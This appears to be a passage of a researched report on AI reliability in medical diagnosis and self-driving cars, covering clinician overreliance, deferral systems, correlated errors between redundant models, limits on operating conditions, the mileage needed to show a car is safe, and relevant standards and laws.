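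*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger experiment, in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Advice from a reasonably good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. Advice from a model with a deliberate bias, such as diagnosing pneumonia too often in patients over 80, lowered it by 11.3 points. The biased model relied on a shortcut, like the networks that used ink marks on the skin, and the clinicians mostly did not detect it. When the researchers added pictures highlighting what the biased model had based its advice on, accuracy fell by 9.1 points instead of 11.3, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

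These clinicians knew they were in an experiment and had no patient to examine, so the size of the effect may differ in a hospital. But both experiments are evidence against the common assumption that a person who makes the final decision will catch the model's errors.

### Showing people the model's doubt

The mammography suggestions were point predictions, without probabilities. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Philipp Tschandl and colleagues (2020) tested several ways of presenting AI advice on skin lesions. Showing readers the probability of every diagnosis helped them more than showing them similar images from a database, and the least experienced readers gained the most. But when the researchers made the advice faulty, it misled readers at every level, including experts. The probabilities show how the model divides its confidence among the diagnoses, so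 a confidently wrong model can make readers confident in the wrong diagnosis.

Prediction sets may be more useful for unfamiliar images. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Dongping Zhang and colleagues compared these sets with displays of the model's top label or top few labels. For easy pictures, the sets led to the same accuracy as the other displays or slightly less. For unfamiliar pictures, they helped more than the other displays, especially when the sets were small. The participants were recruited online and labelled everyday photographs, so this is only indirect evidence about doctors. A short list would plausibly help a doctor who can recognise the right diagnosis when they see it, but a list of thirty diseases would show little more than that the model is uncertain.

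Displaying doubt can also make care worse, even if doctors handle every flagged case better. Suppose a model makes 100 dangerous errors a year, and doctors who check all its output equally carefully catch 50. The hospital then starts flagging uncertain cases. Doctors now catch 80% of the flagged errors, but they check everything else less carefully and catch only 10% of the unflagged ones.

| | Flagged errors caught | Unflagged errors caught | Total caught |
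|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | – | – | 50 |
| Model flags 70 of 100 errors | 56 | 3 | 59 |
| Model flags 40 of 100 errors | 32 | 6 | 38 |

The flags help in the second row and do harm in the third. The display stays the same if a new camera or patient group moves the hospital from one row to the other, as the change from American to Indian retinal photographs did for some methods. The numbers are invented. Measuring how much less careful doctors become with unflagged cases would require a trial in which the model fails to flag some of its errors.

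### Learning when to defer

Chow's rule sends a case to a person whenever the model's confidence is too low, and it charges the same price for every referral. But a person may also find that case hard. Learning to defer compares the two. In its simplest form, with every error equally bad, the system passes on an input $x$ when

$$P(\text{clinician correct} \mid x) - c > \max_k P(y = k \mid x)$$

where the right-hand side is the probability of the model's best label and $c$ is the cost of the clinician's time. If the model is 70% sure about a blurred photograph and dermatologists are right about such photographs 60% of the time, referral makes the result worse. If the model is 85% sure about a lesion on which dermatologists are right 97% of the time, referral is worthwhile for any $c$ below 0.12, though the model is more confident here than in the first case.

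*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham et al., 2023) describes CoDoC, the best-known medical example of a system that chooses between a model's answer and the clinicians'. CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic model and does not need the images. It uses the model's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis from each past case to learn the ranges of scores in which the clinicians were more reliable than the model. For a new case, it uses the clinicians' answer if the score falls in one of those ranges and the model's answer otherwise.

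In UK breast cancer screening, two readers examine each image, and further review settles disagreements. On records from this screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the standard procedure, with the same rate of missed cancers. It would also have cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, the researchers tested it with five commercial models. With three of them, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% compared with using either the model or the clinicians alone, at the same rate of missed cases.

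These results come from stored cases that clinicians had assessed before CoDoC existed. In use, clinicians would see only the cases that the system passed on. They might read those more carefully because the software had flagged them as difficult, or they might lose practice with ordinary images. Either would change the clinicians' accuracy, which the system had relied on to choose which cases to pass on.

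CoDoC also depends on the confidence score. It can learn that clinicians do better than the model when the score is 0.6, but a rare cancer that the model scores as 0.01 is grouped with thousands of healthy patients, for whom the model is nearly always right. No clinician would then see the image, whereas two people would read it in standard double reading. Withholding images from clinicians saves work but removes this protection, so a clinic that adopts such a system would do well to send its radiologists a random sample of the withheld cases.

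### The legal risk of overruling AI

Doctors who spot a model's error still have to decide whether to act against its advice, and fear of a lawsuit may influence them. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which mock jurors considered invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

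When the AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of the jurors sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second. Both percentages were higher than when the AI had also missed the abnormality. They are high partly because the radiologist had made a serious mistake in every version of the story, so they don't measure how much the disagreement added. The jurors were also only reading about a case, and actual courts have decided few cases of this kind.

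This gives doctors a reason to follow an alarm they believe is false. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a bleed at 1%, an unnecessary follow-up scan does 1 unit of harm, and a missed bleed does 50. The scan is worthwhile only if the chance of a bleed is above about 2%, so the radiologist would not order it. If wrongly overruling the AI adds a personal penalty of 60 units, the threshold falls to about 0.9%, and the radiologist orders the scan even though the patient's interests have not changed. Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the research, worries about such extra scans and examinations, which cost money and frighten patients.

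Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI system was wrong. When an abnormality is rare, most of a system's flags can be false alarms, as in the earlier detection example. In that case, a radiologist who dismisses a flag is usually right. Jurors who know only that the system found the bleed can't take this into account.

Bernstein's group also found that doctors could reduce the legal risk by checking the AI's result a second time, if they have time. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians when AI products harm patients. It also wants developers to carry liability insurance and publish performance data. Bettelheim cites research from Johns Hopkins University which found that people tend to hold the physician more responsible than the company that sold the system or the hospital that bought it, even though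 the physician may have had no say in either decision.

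## Safeguards that do not depend on the model's own doubt

Some safety engineers think research on uncertainty estimates should start with the whole system, such as a car, rather than the neural network. Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, argue that engineers cannot make a network safe by itself, because safety is a property of the whole system. Engineers start with the harm the car could do, set safety goals for the car, design a combination of parts that meets them, and only then work out what the network has to get right. If another part of the car can prevent the harm, the network may not need to detect its own errors.

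This approach still uses uncertainty estimates as one kind of fault detector. The engineers list specific faults, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a car, and measure the share of each that the detector catches, called its diagnostic coverage. Aravantinos and Schlicht consider measuring this more useful than asking whether an uncertainty value is realistic, because the car only needs to detect whether the value has crossed a threshold. Other safeguards must handle the faults that the detector misses.

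Engineers mostly use such detectors for hardware, which can fail at random. Ordinary software fails the same way each time, so engineers find and fix the bug. A deterministic network also repeats its errors exactly, but Aravantinos and Schlicht point out that it may detect a pedestrian in one image and miss them in another where they have moved slightly. Nobody can find and fix all such errors in advance, so the car needs protection while it is driving.

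### Two channels instead of one

Suppose a car has two separate ways to detect an obstacle, each misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects something. If the misses are independent, both channels miss an obstacle only once in a million times:

$$0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000001$$

If the second channel misses a tenth of the obstacles that the first one misses, the chance that both miss an obstacle is $0.001 \times 0.1$, or 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times worse, although each channel on its own is as good as before.

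Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, give a general formula for two channels with the same small error rate $p$:

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \rho p + p^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two channels' errors, which is 0 if the channels fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. When $\rho$ is much larger than $p$, the first term is much larger than the second. Halving each channel's error rate then only halves the joint rate, whereas with independent channels it would cut the joint rate to a quarter.

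The benefit also depends on how the car combines the channels. Braking when either one detects an obstacle reduces misses, but the car also brakes for the false alarms of both. The Tesla in the Williston crash would brake only if its camera and radar agreed. This rule reduces needless braking, but a miss by either channel prevents braking, so two independent channels that each miss 1 in 1,000 obstacles would together miss about 2 in 1,000.

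A second channel can be much simpler than the first. A car travelling at speed $v$, with a reaction delay $t$ and a deceleration $a$, needs a distance of

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, this is about 33 metres. A collision check could brake for any solid object in the car's path within that distance, whether or not the main software has labelled it correctly. The factory-fitted braking that Uber had switched off in Tempe was a more elaborate independent check. Such a check acts late, though. If a pedestrian steps into the road 15 metres ahead, it can only reduce the speed of the impact.

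Using different types of sensor helps when a problem affects only one of them. Direct sunlight can blind a camera while radar still measures distances correctly. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes faults that affect several sensors at once. Software can freeze or delay the data before the car combines it. If the car's record of where its sensors are mounted is slightly wrong, objects appear in the wrong place even though each sensor seems to be working. Rain, snow and fog can also degrade both lidar and cameras, according to *Deep Neural Network Perception Models and Robust Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shafiee, Jeddi and colleagues, 2020).

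### Twenty-seven programs that were not independent

Engineers had hoped that ordinary programs written for the same task by separate programmers would make independent errors. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program passed 200 tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

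Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times the about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Many of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the second possibility. Knight and Leveson did not blame the instructions, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. Some parts of the problem may have been harder for everyone.

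A second program still made an undetected failure much less likely. In Knight and Leveson's results, the average program failed about 700 times in a million cases, while the average pair failed together about 13 times. If the failures had been independent, the pair would have failed together about 0.4 times, so the second program gave far less protection than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest.

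This benefit requires a safe response when the programs disagree. On a Swedish railway that used two programs, the signals turned red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, the flap controls disconnected, and the crew could land safely using backup procedures. A car in a fast lane may have no equally safe response.

The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other software. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of describing it inaccurately.

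### Models that learn from the same data

Neural networks trained on the same examples have even more in common than the students did. Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or everyday photographs. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 for networks trained on the same images. Changing the design or the starting weights made almost no difference, but training on separate images lowered the correlation to between 0.57 and 0.66.

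If two networks each missed 10 obstacles in 10,000 and their errors had a correlation of 0.7, both would miss about 7 of the same obstacles. Adding the second network would therefore prevent only about 3 of every 10 misses. The networks in the experiment made far more errors than this, so the example illustrates the formula and does not predict how a car would perform.

Giving the networks different inputs helped more. When five networks received views of three-dimensional digits from different angles, the average correlation was only about 0.25. This supports using different sensors, although the angles were a simplified substitute for a camera, a lidar and a radar.

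The errors were also most strongly correlated where the networks were most confident. For networks trained on the same letters, the correlation was 1.0 in the more confident half of the images and 0.45 in the least confident eighth. The confident predictions may have included few errors, and some of those may have been due to wrong labels in the data. Even so, a second network may help least with confident errors, which an uncertainty estimate also misses.

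Medical models show a similar pattern. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) compares two models and two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. Both models failed on the same image more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. This effect was even stronger for the dermatologists, so a second human opinion is not independent either. But only the models showed a difference by skin tone. Their rate of joint failure was 8.2% higher than independence would predict on the darkest skin and 1.5% lower on the lightest. A clinic that checked one of these models against the other would therefore protect its darker-skinned patients less.

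Updates do not necessarily remove shared errors. The same study followed commercial services that classify text, speech and images. In one case, Amazon's service became more accurate and corrected 78 errors that two competitors also made, but it introduced 78 new errors on cases that both competitors already got wrong.

A second language model may be a weak check too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Models from the same company tended to agree more, but so did some with no known connection. Models built on the same foundation model may also share errors, according to *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025).

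### Limiting where a model can be used

Developers can also keep a model away from conditions it handles badly. For cars, engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. The standard definition, which Abrecht and colleagues quote, includes limits on place, time of day, environment, traffic and type of road.

Such a limit protects people only if something detects when the car reaches it. Place and time are the easiest to check, because a map, a satellite position and a clock do not depend on recognising the scene. Waymo used maps and weather information in this way after its flooding recall. Local weather is harder to check, because a forecast may miss a patch of fog, and the car then has to detect it with sensors that the fog is degrading. It can do this without recognising every object in the fog, for instance by measuring how far away it can still see lane markings.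 If the fog starts during a trip, the car also needs a safe way to stop or leave the road.

Hospitals record patients' ages, so software can stop a model trained on adults from assessing a child. An image file may record which camera took the picture, and software could reject pictures from cameras missing from the training data. In the retinal study, that check would have kept the fifth camera's pictures from the model without any estimate of uncertainty. A nurse could also exclude moles without pigment, since the skin-lesion models did badly on unpigmented melanomas. But a clinic cannot limit a model to the diseases it was trained on, because the clinic would have to know the diagnosis first.

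No list of permitted conditions can be complete. Abrecht and colleagues explain that a developer can describe the lanes, signs and traffic at a junction, but not every possible combination of colours, textures and lighting. An unfamiliar input may therefore occur within the permitted conditions. Conditions can also change after the developer has set the limits, for example when new kinds of vehicles appear or a camera's pictures change as its sensor ages.

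Strict limits also mean that patients outside the permitted group do not benefit from the model and that people on excluded roads have to travel another way.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe

A company might try to avoid these arguments by driving its cars until their record is convincing. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far they would have to drive. If the chance of a death is $F$ per mile, the probability of driving $n$ miles without one is

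$$(1-F)^n$$

To be 95% confident that the death rate is below a chosen limit, the company has to drive far enough that a car at that limit would have only a 5% chance of a perfect record. Setting $(1-F)^n = 0.05$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

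Fleets have grown since then. At the two million miles a week that Waymo was driving in late 2025, 275 million miles would take about two years and eight months. But that distance is enough only if there are no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars had 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, a test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing this with 95% confidence. At two million miles a week, that would take more than a century.

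Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same comparison for reported injuries needs only 161 million miles, or about a year and a half at Waymo's rate. A larger improvement would take fewer miles to show.

The calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same. The software release that led to Waymo's school-bus recall introduced a new error, which could not have shown up in the miles the fleet drove before that release.

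Rare conditions make the problem much worse. Shafiee and colleagues state that thick fog occurs in only 0.01% of typical driving in North America. A company that wanted the same evidence for fog alone would need its cars to drive 275 million miles in fog, assuming the same limit on deaths per mile. The cars would have to cover 2.75 trillion miles of ordinary driving to encounter that much fog, almost as far as all Americans drive in a year. Testing in foggy places would be far quicker, but a company can only do this for conditions it has thought of.

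A good safety record may not rule out failures on unfamiliar inputs that nobody has thought of. Suppose a self-driving car always causes a death in 50 different situations, each of which occurs once in 10 billion miles. Together they would cause one death every 200 million miles, less than half the rate for human drivers. A test of 275 million miles would have a 25% chance of including none of them. If one did occur and the developers fixed the fault, the other 49 would remain.

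The same formula applies to medical tests. If a model detects all 20 cases of a rare cancer in a test set, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. A hospital would need about 300 cases without a miss to show that the rate was below 1%.

Testing two independent channels separately would need much less data, because each could have a higher error rate. Gottschalk and colleagues' most favourable estimate is that testing a car's perception directly requires 1.5 trillion labelled images, while testing two independent channels requires 52 million. But the saving depends on the correlation between the channels' errors being about as small as each channel's error rate, and proving that would take about as many images as the direct test. Butler and Finelli had reached a similar conclusion about conventional software, with or without separately written versions, in *The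 Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

Kalra and Paddock recommend combining road tests with simulations, tests of particular scenarios and limited trials. They also want regulators to revise the rules as new evidence arrives, since some uncertainty will remain when self-driving cars go into use.

### What standards and laws require

The main standards and laws call for developers to manage risks from unexpected conditions, but none makes an uncertainty output a general requirement. Some leave the choice of method to the developer, and others are only recommendations.

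ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise even though no part has broken, such as a network misreading an unfamiliar road sign. According to Abrecht and colleagues, it requires developers to check that the remaining risk from unknown situations is acceptable, and to monitor the vehicles in use to test that conclusion and find new risks. An uncertainty estimate could help with this monitoring, but so could crash reports or recordings of sudden braking.

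ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives more specific guidance on AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. A developer could include uncertainty estimates in that argument or rely on other safeguards. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

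In medicine, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is not legally binding. The agency's January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers describe their training and test data, report performance for relevant groups of patients and plan how to monitor the device after release. Monitoring can reveal that a new scanner or a different mix of patients has made a model less accurate, but usually only after the model has assessed some patients under the new conditions.

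The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding duties for "high-risk" systems, which at the time included many medical devices. Developers must make these systems suitably accurate and robust, tell users about known or foreseeable risks, and monitor performance after sale. People must be able to oversee the systems and remain aware of automation bias. The Act lists backup systems as one way to make a system robust. Most of these duties do not apply directly to cars, which have separate approval rules in the EU.

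A duty to warn users about foreseeable risks helps more with a known weakness, such as poor results on melanomas without pigment, than with a disease or road situation the developer did not foresee. The high-risk duties were also not yet in force in late 2026, because an amending law that took effect in July had postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.
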